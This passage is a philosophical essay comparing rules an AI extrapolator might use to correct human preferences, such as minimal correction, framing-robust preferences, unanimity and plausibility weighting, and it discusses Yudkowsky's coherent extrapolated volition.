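| Correct as little as possible | A person's present outlook deserves some protection |
| Keep only preferences that hold across frames | Giving no advice is better than overruling a choice that may be genuine |
| Act only where all reasonable lists agree | Wrongly acting is worse than wrongly doing nothing |
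| Spread weight across lists | A large benefit on one list can make up for a small loss on another |

Correcting only false beliefs is the easiest of these to defend, because it leaves people's goals alone and Sobel's reply to Enoch supports it. But philosophers disagree about what counts as being informed. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required that she be able to imagine her options accurately. A donor who can repeat that there are 200,000 birds has no false belief about the number, so an adviser following Williams would leave her donation at £50. An adviser following Lewis would first help her imagine the birds, and she might then give more. Choosing between these requirements requires a view about whether it matters that she hasn't taken in what she knows.

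Correcting as little as possible requires a way to measure the size of a correction. To make her two £50 gifts grow in step with the number of birds, the donor could raise one by £4,950 or cut the other by £49.50. The cut is much smaller in pounds, but the two changes are proportionally equal, since each multiplies or divides a gift by 100. An extrapolator that measured in pounds would therefore make many inconsistent donors less generous. The rule also favours a person's present outlook, so it isn't a neutral way to decide whether status quo bias is an error.

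Bernheim and Rangel's method keeps only the preferences that don't reverse between settings. Thoma points out that one can defend this deference as respect for people's autonomy, even if they are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. But it is hard to decide which differences between settings are mere framing. The position of the cake seems to be framing for the cafeteria customer. But the mother who wouldn't exchange her son would have been just as attached to the other boy if she had raised him. If an analyst treats her history with her son as framing, her preference reverses between frames, and the method gives no reason to leave her son with her. Her preference stands if the analyst treats that history as part of what she is choosing. Counting more differences as framing can only reduce the number of preferences that survive, so an analyst who counted every difference would have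 no advice to give.

Requiring all reasonable lists to agree has a similar weakness. In the example with 16 lists, suppose the replacement programme would save 14,000 foreigners. The woman would then switch under every list except the one with no corrections. Whether the rule supports switching therefore depends on whether that list counts as reasonable. And if the extrapolator does nothing because the lists disagree, the current programme continues, which is the same outcome as under the uncorrected list.

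Requiring more agreement before acting than before holding back may still be sensible. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. He thinks this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When an extrapolation is too unpredictable, he would have the AI call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This caution makes sense if doing nothing is safe, but less so if people will die while the AI waits. In the same essay, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about rules that require wide agreement, because people might never agree to relax them, as with the club's two-thirds rule.

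An extrapolator can avoid the deadlock by judging how plausible each list is and choosing whatever does best on average, weighted by plausibility. For instance, the large increase in Germany's credit for late retirement gains €8,219 per worker if the reluctance to work past 65 is a bias and loses €523 if it is a preference, so the increase is worth making if the chance of a bias is more than about 6%.

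That calculation works because both results are in euros. Comparing a loyal outlook with an impartial one is harder. Suppose the extrapolator gives equal weight to the two versions of the woman with £1,000. A pound for her family is worth 10 to the loyal version and 1 to the impartial version, an average of 5.5. A pound for strangers is worth 5 to both, so her family gets the money. But being impartial means only that everyone counts equally, so the extrapolator could just as well say that the impartial woman gives everyone a weight of 10. A pound for her family is then worth 10 to her, and a pound for strangers is worth 50. The averages become 10 for her family and 27.5 for strangers, so strangers get the money.

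The impartial woman would make the same choices under both descriptions. The descriptions differ in whether becoming impartial means caring less about her family or more about strangers. Her behaviour can't show which is correct, for much the same reason that it couldn't separate a planner from a reward, so the extrapolator has to choose a common scale.

### Neutral about outcomes, but not about procedure

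People who ask for a neutral rule may want one that doesn't favour any outcome in advance, or they may want a procedure that doesn't rest on values at all. Sobel's ice cream test is neutral about outcomes, since the researchers don't need to know or care which flavour will win. But it still assumes that the flavour should decide the result and the toothpaste shouldn't. Hardly anyone would object to that, though many would object if an extrapolator made the same kind of assumption by preventing family loyalty from deciding the result.

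Yudkowsky acknowledges this about his own proposal, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also has to choose whether to extrapolate each person separately or humankind together. He prefers to do it together, partly because of infants. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, though her parents want this for her. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn her into something very unlike a human being. Yudkowsky suspects that this would be terrible, but he allows that later generations might disagree, and says that choosing individual extrapolation would decide the moral question in advance. Extrapolating everyone together leaves the question open for longer, but it lets other people's wishes affect what happens to the baby.

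A more modest aim is to find a procedure that people with opposed values could all accept. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice would stop an atheist American from ruining the future with his own AI. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate what everyone in the world would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky would give the programmers the same advice.

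This is the best case for a procedure that different sides can share, but it also depends on values. The programmers have to believe they might be wrong and care about finding rules their opponents could accept. Many people hold those values, including many who disagree about almost everything else.

But people can agree to extrapolate without agreeing on which biases to correct. The programmers and the American might both accept "knew more", because each side expects the facts to support it. Each would probably be happy to see in-group favouritism removed from the other, but might describe its own loyalty as devotion to what is right and ask to keep it.
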